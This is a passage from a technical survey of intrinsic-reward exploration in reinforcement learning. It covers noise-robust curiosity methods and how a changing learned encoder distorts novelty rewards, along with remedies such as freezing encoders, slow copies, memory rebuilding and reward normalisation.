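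The experiments tested CIG in six grid-world and six robot or puzzle tasks, with five runs each and no external reward during training. CIG had the best overall score, and its advantage over plain disagreement was largest where successive steps provided the same information. But APT had about twice as many successes as CIG in one maze without noise, and plain disagreement and RND reached full coverage before CIG in an easy object-handling task. The correction seems not to help when exploration is already easy. It also still depends on the encoder to determine what counts as the same information, because CIG compares deviations in latent space.

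### Learning progress

Instead of asking how wrong the model is, or how much several models differ, an agent can measure whether the model is improving. For a single transition, the simplest version of this idea is

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where the two terms are the model's prediction errors on that transition before and after a training update. In front of the screen, both should be 0.25, so the agent earns nothing. It also earns nothing in a room it already predicts perfectly. It earns most where the model is learning fastest, and it needs only one model.

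The common objection is that progress is hard to estimate, as the screen illustrates. Suppose the model predicts 0.50, the digit 1 appears, and a training step moves the prediction to 0.51. The squared error on this observation drops from 0.25 to 0.2401, an apparent gain of about 0.01. If the digit had been 0, the prediction would have moved to 0.49 for the same gain. But the expected error on a fresh digit has risen slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2501. An agent that tests the model on the observation it has just trained on will therefore mistake fitting noise for progress at every step.

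Testing on fresh observations removes this bias but not the randomness of a single sample, and real progress from one update is often very small. If the model needs many examples before its predictions of a transition start to improve, progress is also zero at first, and the agent may leave too soon.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reply to the objection with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It trains a second network, $g$, to predict the average log error that the previous version of the world model made on a given observation and action. The reward compares this average with the current model's error on a new transition:

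$$r_{\text{int}} = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}\big(o_{t+1},\, f(o_t, a_t)\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over the image. Averaging over many past errors reduces the noise, and the current model has not yet trained on the transition that tests it. For the screen, both terms are $\log 0.25$ and the reward is 0. A fall in error from 0.04 to 0.01 earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39. So does a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001, which means that the agent can also earn reward for refining predictions that are already good.

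Hou and colleagues prove that if the errors come from independent, normally distributed noise, the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and the two reach zero together. A small reward therefore implies a small information gain, but the reward may be large even when the gain is small. A reward computed by comparing two versions of the model on a single sample lacks this guarantee and can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

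In practice, LPM could also give a negative reward for entering an unfamiliar room, if $g$ predicts a low error there and the world model's error is large. This did not prevent exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward rose sharply when the agent reached a new region.

The main exploration test used ten runs per condition in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 distinct positions. In one condition, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, choosing to stand still replaced the camera image with a random photograph. LPM reached 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, more than any other method tested. Without noise, it was just behind ETD, the method based on temporal distance, which reached 1,276.

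The drawback of this robustness is clearer in *Mountain Car*, a simple task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided its states into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. They also made a noisy version, in which one action freezes the car and returns random observations.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
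| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |

Noise reduced LPM's performance the least, but disagreement performed better without noise. With noise, LPM led disagreement by six percentage points, but its results varied by about 15 points over five runs, so it is unclear which method is better in that setting. For an agent facing a real screen, that might be enough reason to prefer the method that needs less compute.

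LPM predicts images instead of latent states, so it doesn't need a learned representation. The drawback is that the key's 20 pixels hardly affect an error averaged over the whole image.

### Estimating the noise floor

To estimate how much the model can still improve, *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares the model's current error with the error expected to remain after training.

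Their argument starts from the model's improvement on everything the agent has seen, which would be expensive to calculate after each update. But the improvements on any one transition add up to a simple difference. If its error falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then to 0.4, then to 0.3, the improvements are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their sum, 0.6, is the first error minus the last. If future rewards are not discounted, the agent can therefore use a separate reward for each transition:

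$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{before}} - c(s, a)$$

Here $e_{\text{before}}$ is again the error before the update, and $c$ is a critic that predicts the irreducible error, which training cannot remove. The critic learns from the world model's error just after each update. Early in training, that error is a poor estimate of the irreducible error, but the critic pools it over many visits and similar states. Learning how hard a transition is to predict should also be easier than learning to predict its outcome.

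Replacing the critic with a constant zero turns the formula into the ordinary prediction-error reward. Replacing it with the single error after an update gives one-step learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang can thus treat Schmidhuber's two rewards as different guesses about the noise floor. For the screen, a correct critic outputs 0.25 and the agent earns no reward.

The method was tested in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 bits, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the boundary and can move in four directions. The table gives the world model's average error in predicting the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

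| Intrinsic reward | Final error on fixed cells |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |
| Error minus the learned critic | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's coordinates | 2.22 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the bit patterns | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every bit has an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}$, or about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction errors therefore ended up with a model that was useless for the half of the grid it could have learned. The agent that sought one-step progress did much better, but still worse than random actions, which supports the objection about estimation. The large gap between the two versions of RND is due entirely to their different inputs.

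By step 400, the learned critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise floor, long before the world model had learned the fixed patterns. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent using this critic spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random actions and 95% for the agent given the true noise floor.

This is good evidence that an averaged estimate can make learning progress a usable reward, but the test is narrow. No walls block the agent, which makes random actions unusually effective. Visit counts should spread an agent roughly evenly over the grid, so their poor result may be due as much to how the policy learned from the reward as to the reward itself. The comparison also leaves out ensemble disagreement.

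Most importantly for a learned world model, the agent's coordinates are set by hand and do not change. In a latent space, the critic would have to estimate a noise floor for errors whose scale changes as the encoder trains. This changing scale affects every reward computed from latent states.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues remove noise from the prediction error by letting the model see the random part of the outcome. If we bet on a six and lose, we could not have predicted the loss, but once we know that the die landed on two, the loss makes perfect sense. We have nothing more to learn about the game. Their method therefore trains a network to produce a hindsight vector $u$ from the present state, the action and the next state, and gives $u$ to the model as an extra input:

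$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\eta}\,\|z_{t+1} - f(z_t, a_t, u)\|^2 + \log\frac{p(u \mid z_t, a_t)}{p(u)}\Big]$$

where $\eta$ balances the terms. For the screen, $u$ can hold the digit, which reduces the first term to zero. The second term stops the network from simply copying the whole next state into $u$, because it penalises any information that the model could have predicted from the present state and action. In theory, the reward falls to zero once all the networks are optimal, even in a random environment.

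Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore and tested it in a small maze where doing nothing filled the image with random pixels. The original agent chose that action endlessly and RND also performed badly, but the agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without the noise. They also tested it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. Without external reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight reached most of the rooms. The two versions performed equally well when the game was deterministic.

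These results come from three runs per setting, and a broader test on ten hard Atari games used only one run per game. The method avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, but it depends on another learned network to identify which part of an outcome was random. Early in training, that network can put something learnable into $u$, and the agent then has less reason to explore it.

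## How a changing representation distorts the intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward should change during training, since an agent should receive less for searching a room it has already searched ten times than for searching a new one. With a learned encoder, though, the reward for a transition can also rise or fall when the agent has learned nothing new about it.

### Three sources of change

Suppose the agent in the building walks from the corridor into the empty third room, and its intrinsic reward is the forward model's prediction error. Early in training, the reward for this step is 0.4. Much later, the reward for the same action, with the same images before and after it, is 0.1.

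The reward may have fallen for the right reason, because the agent went back to the room and collected more data. It may also have fallen because the forward model trained for longer on the old data, which can lower the error without any new visits. The error can rise again if the network forgets the room while training on others. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski et al., 2023) lists slow adaptation and forgetting among the weaknesses of rewards that come from a trained network.

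The encoder may also have started to map the two images to different latent states. Burda and colleagues distinguish this change from the training of the forward model, which they call "intrinsic to the method", and recommend changing the features as little as possible. The two are hard to separate in practice because the forward model predicts latent states. When the encoder changes, the model's predictions become wrong even for transitions it had learned, and it has to train again to regain its accuracy.

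Some changes to the encoder only alter the coordinates of the latent states, so situations that had different latent states still do. Other changes alter which situations share a latent state, and only these can reflect something the agent has learned about the building.

### Scale

Suppose that further training doubles every latent vector, and that the forward model keeps up by doubling its predictions. Then

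$$\|2f - 2z\|^2 = 4\,\|f - z\|^2$$

so every transition earns four times as much, although the agent has met nothing new. The agent learns from $r_{\text{ext}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{int}}$, so the effect is the same as quadrupling $\lambda$. If the designer had balanced exploration against the reward for entering the fourth room, that balance is gone.

Some intrinsic rewards are less sensitive. The table shows numerical examples from the previous section with the latent vectors doubled, assuming that all the models have adapted to the new scale.

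| Intrinsic reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error at the screen | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble variance at the new door | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| APT, with all neighbours 2 away | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Expected information gain, with $v = 0.02$ and noise variance 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| RSSM divergence at a screen with two pictures | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last two rewards compare probability distributions, and stretching the distributions by the same factor doesn't change the comparison.

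When the scale of the representation changes, a correction for noise can fail until it adjusts. If an agent used Bhaskara and Wang's critic in latent space and the latent vectors doubled in magnitude, the critic would at first still estimate the screen's noise floor at 0.25, although the error there would now be 1. Until the critic adjusted, the agent would earn an intrinsic reward of 0.75 for watching random pictures.

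The reward itself could cause such growth. *RIDE* (2020) rewards an agent for the distance between consecutive latent states. It computes this distance with a separate encoder, because an agent using its policy network's representation could raise its reward just by learning latent states that are far apart.

Scale can also grow without any such incentive. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked the size of the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation function in agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning policies. It grew in every Atari game and simulated robot task they tried. They studied policy networks, so this is only indirect evidence about encoders for an intrinsic reward, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't expect the scale to stay constant on its own.

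### Rotation

Most training losses also don't fix the orientation of the latent space. If the encoder rotates every latent vector and the decoder's first layer reverses the rotation, the reconstructed image and the loss stay the same. Ermolov and Sebe's whitening condition, which gives each coordinate a variance of 1, prevents changes of scale but allows any rotation.

Rotation does the most damage to a reward that compares new latent states with a summary of old ones, such as the matrix $C$ in E3B. Let $\lambda_C = 1$, and suppose the agent has spent nine steps in the hall, which has the latent state $(1, 0)$. Then $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and another step in the hall earns

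$$\frac{1^2}{10} + \frac{0^2}{1} = 0.1$$

Now the encoder rotates the latent space by 45 degrees, while $C$ keeps its old entries. The hall moves to about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and earns

$$\frac{0.5}{10} + \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.55$$

A situation new to the agent, which would have earned 1 at $(0, 1)$, moves to $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and also earns 0.55, so the reward no longer distinguishes it from the hall. If the rotation were 90 degrees, the hall would earn 1 and the new situation 0.1. Recomputing $C$ from re-encoded observations would restore the correct values.

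E3B resets $C$ at the start of each episode, as Malegaonkar and colleagues describe, so it mixes old and new directions only if the encoder changes during an episode. A version that kept $C$ for the agent's lifetime would mix them all the time.

Prediction error has a similar problem until the forward model adapts to the new representation. If the model had learned to predict $(1, 0)$ perfectly, the same 45-degree rotation would raise its squared error from 0 to about 0.59.

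### Splitting and merging

An encoder can also begin to distinguish situations that used to share a latent state. For example, an agent might turn its latent states into discrete codes and count its visits to each code. Suppose it has been in the hall 100 times, 99 times without the key and once with it, and its encoder does not yet represent whether it has the key. The hall then has one code, which earns an intrinsic reward of $0.1\beta$, the same as with a hand-crafted state that omitted the key.

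Then the encoder learns to represent the key, so it gives the hall two codes. The intrinsic reward should still be about $0.1\beta$ for the hall without the key and $\beta$ for the hall with it.

The old count doesn't show how the 100 visits divide between the two codes. If both codes inherit it, the bonus for the hall with the key is still only $0.1\beta$. If both start from zero, the agent gets a large reward for walking through the hall without the key, which it has already done 99 times. Only a recount, in which the current encoder processes the stored observations again, gives the correct counts of 99 and 1, and it fails if the replay buffer has already discarded the one visit with the key.

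Merging has the opposite effect. If the encoder stops representing the key, the counts of 99 and 1 are combined into 100 again, and the reward for the hall with the key drops from $\beta$ to $0.1\beta$ without a visit. On a graph of the reward, this drop looks like successful exploration. But merging is an improvement when the situations are alike, because it removes novelty that wasn't worth pursuing.

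### Collapse

In the extreme case, the encoder maps every image to the same vector. Prediction error, ensemble disagreement and distances between latent states then all fall to zero, as if the agent had nothing left to learn. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this risk to using the same encoder to produce both the latent state the model predicts from and the target it must predict.

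Collapse can also be partial. Moalla and colleagues measured how many dimensions were needed to account for 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer of their policy networks. This number eventually declined in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot set-ups, and it fell sooner when the agent made more training passes over each batch of data. In the worst cases, every neuron in the layer was inactive and the network gave the same action probabilities in every state. An intrinsic reward computed from such a layer could not depend on which state the agent was in.

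Normalising the reward can hide the problem. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a novelty score does not keep a consistent scale over time if the agent normalises it with statistics from the current batch. Suppose three episodes have novelty scores of 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the latent space later shrinks, or the agent's behaviour becomes almost uniform, the scores might be 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, but the normalised values would be the same. The agent would still get a clear ranking of its episodes, even though their novelty barely differs.

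### Learning from a moving reward

An agent's value function estimates how much reward will follow from each state, so it has to track every change in the intrinsic reward. Suppose the agent can receive 0.01 per step forever in one part of the building. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of being there is 1. If the latent vectors double and the reward is a squared error, each step gives 0.04 and the value should be 4.

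Getting there can take a long time, because an agent that learns from one-step predictions uses its old estimate as part of each new target. In the simplest case, a single state leads back to itself and each update closes 1% of the gap between the estimate and its target:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.01\,(0.04 + 0.99V - V)$$

The distance from 4 then shrinks by only 0.01% per update, so it takes about 6,900 updates to halve. Multi-step returns speed this up, but if the scale keeps changing, the value function may never converge.

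Training on a moving target may also make a network less able to fit later targets. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, both the policy and value networks became worse at fitting new targets as training went on. The agents learned from external rewards, so we don't know how much a drifting intrinsic reward adds to this effect.

### Stale rewards and stale states

Many agents learn from a replay buffer, and some store the intrinsic reward with each transition. The buffer then contains rewards from different versions of the encoder, so drift can reverse the order of two rewards as well as inflate them. Suppose the agent earned 0.2 for entering a new room, and then the latent vectors doubled in length. A routine turn in the corridor, worth 0.1 on the old scale, now goes into the buffer as 0.4. An agent that trains on both rewards will learn that the corridor is twice as rewarding as the new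 room.

Stored rewards also go out of date when the states are fixed, because a first visit stays in the buffer with its full reward of $\beta$ however often the agent returns. But with fixed states, the agent can correct the reward by looking up the current count.

Dreamer-style agents can avoid storing intrinsic rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 intrinsic objectives into a common Dreamer framework, which computes the reward for imagined rollouts during training. The framework also blocks the gradients from the reward's own networks, so the reward can influence the encoder only through the data the agent collects.

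But those networks take the RSSM's memory vector $h_t$ as input, and $h_t$ changes as the world model trains. This undermines even a reward based on a frozen random network, because the network's output for the same history changes whenever the RSSM does.

Encoder drift can also spread through imagined rollouts, because the transition model uses each predicted latent state to predict the next. *VIGOR* (2026), which trains agents to cope with changes in how their surroundings look, describes this effect. If a mismatch between the encoder and the transition model grew by 10% at each step, it would be about 4.6 times as large after 16 steps, and rewards near the end of the rollout would be the least reliable.

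Agents with memory sometimes store their recurrent states too. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues found that when stored experience comes from older versions of the network, the delay leads to representational drift and out-of-date recurrent states. For example, an old state might record in one coordinate that the agent holds the key, while the current network uses another. An agent replaying the sequence from that state would then start with the wrong memory. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses "representation drift" in this narrower sense, for errors in recreating a recurrent state.

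### Old latent states in a long memory

A novelty reward that compares the current latent state with stored ones requires all of them to come from roughly the same encoder. How badly encoder drift affects the reward depends mainly on how long the memory lasts. Saade and colleagues expect little trouble in Never Give Up because it clears its episodic memory after every episode, which leaves the encoder little time to change.

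Their own method, RECODE, keeps its memory for much longer. It groups similar latent states into clusters, keeps a count for each cluster, and rewards the agent for latent states with few counts nearby. In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, some clusters dated back thousands of episodes. Over that time, the encoder may stop producing latent states near a cluster, which then wastes memory.

Such a cluster can be hard to remove. When RECODE needs space, it removes a cluster with a probability proportional to $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the cluster's count. A cluster with a count of 100 is therefore 10,000 times less likely to be removed than one with a count of 1. This protects well-established memories whether or not they are useful, so Saade and colleagues make all counts decay over time.

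An outdated cluster could also make the agent ignore an unfamiliar room because of visits to somewhere else. If the encoder later places the room right next to a cluster with a count of 100, the agent will earn only about a tenth of the reward it should for a first visit.

In Keller and colleagues' experiments, Never Give Up gave the best transfer to new tasks when the agent had to combine skills and saw only images. They attribute this to its use of both an episodic and a lifelong memory in addition to the world model's memory. It may also have helped that the episodic memory is short-lived, which limits its exposure to drift in the representation.

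### When the reward also changes the encoder

Representation drift can cause further drift if the encoder learns from the intrinsic reward. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) trains latent states so that the distance between two of them reflects how much they differ in reward and in the states that follow. When the method adds an intrinsic reward for curiosity, the target distances also change as that reward changes.

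Suppose two rooms are identical except that the agent has visited one of them once and the other 100 times. A count-based reward would be $\beta$ in the first room and $0.1\beta$ in the second, so the encoder would learn to place the rooms apart. After another thousand visits to each, the rewards would be almost equal and the encoder would move the rooms together again. The rooms' latent states would have differed only because of the agent's visit history. According to the 2021 paper, this effect should fade as the agent explores and its predictions improve. That seems reasonable for a reward that goes to zero, but not for prediction error when the agent faces a screen that changes at random, because that error stays above zero.

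### Hidden parameters and partial observability

Creus Castanyer and colleagues formalize the general problem by writing the intrinsic reward as $\mathcal{B}(s, a \mid \phi_t)$, where $\phi_t$ is whatever determines how the agent measures novelty at time $t$. For a count-based reward, $\phi_t$ is the table of counts. If $\phi_t$ changes and the policy cannot observe it, the reward is no longer a function of just the observed state and action. The full state is $(s, \phi_t)$, but the agent observes only $s$, so the problem becomes a POMDP.

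An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but a POMDP may have none that depends only on the current observation. Creus Castanyer and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. Suppose pressing a left button earns 1 at odd steps, pressing a right button earns 1 at even steps, and every step looks the same to the agent. Any policy without a memory or a clock then earns 0.5 per step on average, while one that alternates left and right earns 1.

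Novelty rewards have the same structure. Suppose an agent stands in a hall between two rooms, earns 1 for its first visit to each, and has time for two trips. If it chooses the left room with probability $p$ each time, it expects to earn

$$1 + 2p(1-p)$$

which is at most 1.5. An agent that can see its visit counts goes to each room once and earns 2.

This also applies to fixed states, but a learned encoder adds more hidden parameters. Creus Castanyer and colleagues name the weights of auxiliary networks as a source of non-stationarity, but their analysis of E3B treats the matrix $C$ as the only changing component, which is true only while the encoder is fixed. In the rotation example, the same image and the same $C$ gave a reward of 0.1 before the encoder changed and 0.55 afterwards. A policy that could see $C$, as they propose, would therefore still be unable to predict its reward.

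Their argument also requires that the agent can update $\phi_t$ from the latest transition alone. Counts satisfy this, since each visit adds 1 to a single entry. An encoder trained on random batches from the replay buffer does not, because its next weights depend on everything in the buffer. A complete state would have to include the weights and the buffer, which are far too large to give a policy as input. A recurrent policy could in principle infer some of this from recent rewards, but drift may occur over millions of steps, much longer than the memory of such a policy usually spans.

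The argument shows that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist, but it does not quantify how much reward the agent loses without one. If the encoder changes slowly compared with the policy, the agent can keep relearning and may lose very little.

### Measurements of drift

There is little direct evidence on how far latent states drift in an exploring agent, and even less on how much of the change in its intrinsic reward comes from that drift. The closest evidence comes from related problems.

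*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained recurrent networks on a series of tasks while replaying data from earlier ones. Accuracy on almost every task stayed at 0.95 or above, but the networks' internal states kept changing. The average activity of the units was more stable than the exact timing of their responses. So a world model's latent space may keep changing after its losses level off. This matters for exploration because many intrinsic rewards depend on exact positions in that space.

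*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured the effect on a reward directly, but in language model training. It computed an additional reward from vector representations of a prompt and a response, taken from either a frozen network or the model being trained. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the reward was 0.002 with the frozen network and 0.087 with the changing one. The final model's win rate on a standard comparison of chatbot answers was 90.8% with the frozen network and 87.1% with the changing one.

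The same paper proves that, for smooth reward functions, the reward changes by at most a constant times the distance the representations have moved, though the constant can be large. The bound does not cover an agent that counts discrete codes, because a tiny movement across the boundary between two codes can change the reward from $0.1\beta$ to $\beta$.

The most direct measurement in an exploring agent comes from Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*. Their agents see a maze from above and practise reaching goals that they draw at random from the latent space of a VAE. The VAE trains on images the agents collect along the way. To measure drift, Castanet and colleagues took images from all over the maze and calculated how far the latent mean $\mu(x_i)$ of each had moved since the last check:

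$$d_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\mu_t(x_i) - \mu_{t-1}(x_i)\|$$

They did this in four mazes with six runs each. In RIG, a method whose VAE trains on past images chosen uniformly, the latent states almost stopped moving because the agent had got stuck at the first U-turn and was no longer collecting anything new. Their own method, DRAG, gives more weight to images that the VAE represents poorly. Its latent states kept moving, and more consistently from run to run. Across the mazes and a robot-arm task, DRAG's agents learned to reach about 80% of test goals, compared with under 60% for RIG even with the best of four rules for choosing goals.

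The measure can be large even when the agent has learned nothing. For example, rotating the whole latent space by 45 degrees would move a point at distance 1 from the centre by 0.77. Cause and effect are also unclear, because new images change the encoder, and an encoder that represents new places well helps the agent collect new images.

### When drift helps

Castanet and colleagues conclude that designers should distinguish two kinds of shift. The first is a change in the meaning of the latent states that the policy receives, which makes learning unstable. Their training was less stable when the policy did not use a delayed copy of the encoder. The second is a change in the images the encoder trains on, which they consider essential to exploration.

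When the encoder first separates the hall with the key from the hall without it, the reward for the hall with the key should rise from $0.1\beta$ to $\beta$, even though the agent may not have been there for thousands of steps. The hall is worth exploring again because the agent can now tell the two halls apart. Suppressing all sudden increases in the reward for old observations would remove this signal along with the false ones.

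A frozen encoder avoids both problems. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021), which introduced RE3, argues that a fixed representation gives a more stable reward because the distance between any two states never changes. But in Burda and colleagues' comparison on Atari, inverse dynamics features that kept changing during training did about as well as frozen random ones. The two kinds of features also keep different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift, but it suggests that stability alone is not enough. If a frozen encoder gives the hall the same latent state with and without the key, later experience won't teach the agent to tell them apart.

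## Keeping the intrinsic reward usable while the representation learns

Freezing the encoder is still the first remedy to try because it takes the least work. It is also a useful test, since drift is probably not the main problem if exploration stays just as erratic. The other remedies let the encoder keep learning. They slow its changes, update what the agent computed from older latent states, or make the policy depend less on a changing reward.

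### Freezing a random encoder

RE3 passes each image through a network that keeps its random starting weights, so the agent can compute each image's latent state once and store it permanently. A buffer of 500,000 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels takes up about 6.1 gigabytes, while the same number of 50-coordinate latent vectors takes up 0.1 gigabytes.

RND freezes only its target network, so the reward for a familiar observation still falls as the predictor trains, as intended. In both cases the frozen network must take the image itself as input, rather than a world model's changing memory.

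But a random encoder never learns what matters. If it is linear, it roughly preserves the relative distances between images, so a change that is small in pixels stays small. If each affected pixel changes by one unit, removing the key changes 20 pixels and moves the image by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. A new picture on the screen changes 2,048 pixels and moves the image by about 45. The picture therefore counts as about ten times as novel as the missing key, however long the agent trains.

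The evidence for using frozen random features varies with the environment and the method. They did nearly as well as learned features in Burda and colleagues' Atari comparison, but in a single run of Ermolov and Sebe's method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, they reduced the score to zero.

### Pretraining, then freezing

An encoder that is trained first and then frozen can be informative and stable if it is trained on the right images. Tam and colleagues used an encoder trained on captioned photographs. Without such a dataset, an agent has to collect images itself, and at first it sees little beyond its starting point.

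Burda and colleagues do freeze two statistics learned from early data, the mean and standard deviation of the observations. They calculate both from 10,000 steps taken by a random agent and use them to normalise all later observations. This works because estimating two statistics requires far less varied data than training an encoder. In the building, 10,000 random steps would probably be enough to estimate the average brightness of an image, but none of the images would show the fourth room.

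A designer can also let the agent explore for a while, train the encoder on the images it collected, freeze the encoder, and let the agent explore again. Each round then gives the next encoder better images to train on. The algorithms in the next section work in phases like these, and some come with proofs.

### Updating the encoder slowly or in steps

Tang and colleagues kept training their encoder while the agent counted visits. In addition to their fixed random hash, they trained an autoencoder whose middle layer outputs numbers between 0 and 1. They rounded these numbers to bits and shortened the result with SimHash. Further training can flip a bit, which maps a familiar image to an empty entry in the table of counts.

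Their training loss makes such flips less likely by penalising outputs near the middle of the range, so unused bits settle at 0 or 1. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 flips a bit, but a shift from 0.98 to 0.96 doesn't. They also added noise to the middle layer, which forces the network to keep the outputs for different images well apart, and updated the autoencoder only once every few rounds of policy training. The learned codes averaged 75 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, more than the fixed hash on raw pixels but less than a third of the hash's score with hand-designed preprocessing.

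Another option is to compute the reward with a slow copy of the encoder. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the encoder in training and $\phi$ for those of the copy, each update sets

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

The copy closes half of its gap to the encoder in about 69 updates with $\alpha = 0.99$, and in about 6,900 with $\alpha = 0.9999$. A slow copy smooths out sudden changes, but it eventually makes the same changes as the encoder, so it helps only if the policy can adapt as fast as the copy changes. It also delays useful changes. If the encoder learns to represent the key, the reward reflects this only once the copy has caught up.

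A designer can hold the encoder fixed and replace it at set intervals. Between replacements, the reward changes only because of what the agent does and what its other networks learn. But each replacement changes all the latent states at once, so the agent has to rebuild any memory that contains old ones.

### Rebuilding the memory

The 2021 version of Go-Explore, published in *Nature*, updates its archive of cells when its state representation changes. It still shrinks each frame to a small grey image, but it chooses the width, height and number of grey levels itself. From time to time it tests different settings on a sample of recent frames and checks how the frames divide into cells. If almost every frame gets its own cell, the algorithm can't recognise places it has already visited, and if nearly all frames share one cell, it can't detect new places. It keeps the settings that give the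 best division and converts the archive to the new cells.

This version beat the previous best results on all the hard-exploration Atari games its developers tried. Other parts of the algorithm had changed too, so the scores don't show how much the recomputed cells contributed. Rebuilding is easier here than with a neural encoder, because the description has only three settings.

An agent with a learned encoder can rebuild its memory by running stored images through the current network. With 500,000 stored images, each rebuild takes 500,000 encoder passes, which is practical every few hours but not after every update. Keeping fewer images makes rebuilds faster but may lose rare ones. If the agent has been in the hall with the key once and keeps a random tenth of its images, it has a 90% chance of losing that visit. If it does, the recount gives the hall with the key a count of zero and a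 reward that is too high. This is the milder kind of error, because the agent will go back and look again.

The simplest solution is to discard old exploration data. Never Give Up and E3B clear their episodic memory after every episode, and RECODE gradually decays old counts. This limits the damage from representation drift, but the agent loses its record of what it explored long ago.

### Recomputing rewards during replay

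If the replay buffer stores observations and actions but no intrinsic rewards, the agent can compute each reward with the current encoder when it samples the transition. This prevents the reversal in the last section, where outdated rewards made a turn in the corridor look better than a new room.

For rewards based on prediction error or ensemble disagreement, this adds little work in a Dreamer-style agent, because the world model already encodes every image in the batch for its own training. Keller and colleagues use batches of 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 steps in total.

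Rewards that compare a state with a memory are harder to recompute. A sampled state is often already in the memory, so the agent has to exclude it from the comparison, or its nearest neighbor will be itself, at distance zero. Comparing 1,024 sampled states with 500,000 stored ones would also take 512 million distance calculations per batch, so in practice the agent compares each state with a random subset of the memory.

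An episodic reward also depends on the whole episode so far. To recompute E3B's reward at step 300, the agent needs the matrix $C$ from the first 299 steps, but a sampled sequence may contain only the last 64 of them. Keller and colleagues use even less history, because they compute intrinsic rewards on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. Their version of Never Give Up compares each imagined state only with earlier states in the same rollout, so its reward doesn't reflect that the agent has already spent the whole episode in the hall. It still gave the best results in their image-based tests of combined skills, so an incomplete episodic memory can be good enough.

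Recomputing corrects the reward but not the policy's inputs. If the policy reads latent states, their meaning still changes under it.

### Blocking gradients

The encoder should not learn to raise or lower the intrinsic reward directly. *RIDE* avoids this with a separate encoder. Keller and colleagues instead share one world model among all their objectives and use a stop-gradient, which passes numbers forward unchanged but sends no training signal back.

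Stopping the gradient prevents the reward's networks from changing the world model and makes the policy treat each reward as a fixed number. The predictor of external reward can't change the world model during exploration either, so finding a new external reward does not suddenly reorganise the latent space.

Keller and colleagues block these gradients for all 24 objectives, so they did not test what happens without the block. Their results give some evidence that a shared, drifting latent space is usable. Their simplest reward, the error in predicting the world model's own next memory vector, had a mean gain of 17.7% across nine settings, compared with 12.8% for ICM, which learns additional features on top of that vector.

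Blocking also has a drawback, because the encoder gets no signal about which details matter for the reward. *SENSEI* does let its reward for interesting states train the world model. The risk is small there because the reward comes from a pretrained model's judgements of images, so the encoder can't raise it by moving latent states apart. Blocking is most important when the reward is a distance or an error in the latent space that the encoder controls.

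### Normalising the reward

Many agents divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, keep running averages of the reward, $m$, and of its square, $q$. After each batch, they update

$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,m_{\text{batch}}, \qquad q \leftarrow 0.99\,q + 0.01\,q_{\text{batch}}$$

and use

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_{\text{int}}}{\sqrt{q - m^2}}$$

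(They also correct for the averages' starting value of zero.)

If the rewards have a mean and standard deviation both equal to 1 and the latent vectors suddenly double in length, squared errors become four times as large, and so at first does the normalised reward. As the running estimate of the standard deviation adjusts, the reward falls to 2.2 times its proper size after 10 batches and 1.2 times after 69. A slow drift in scale has little effect on the agent.

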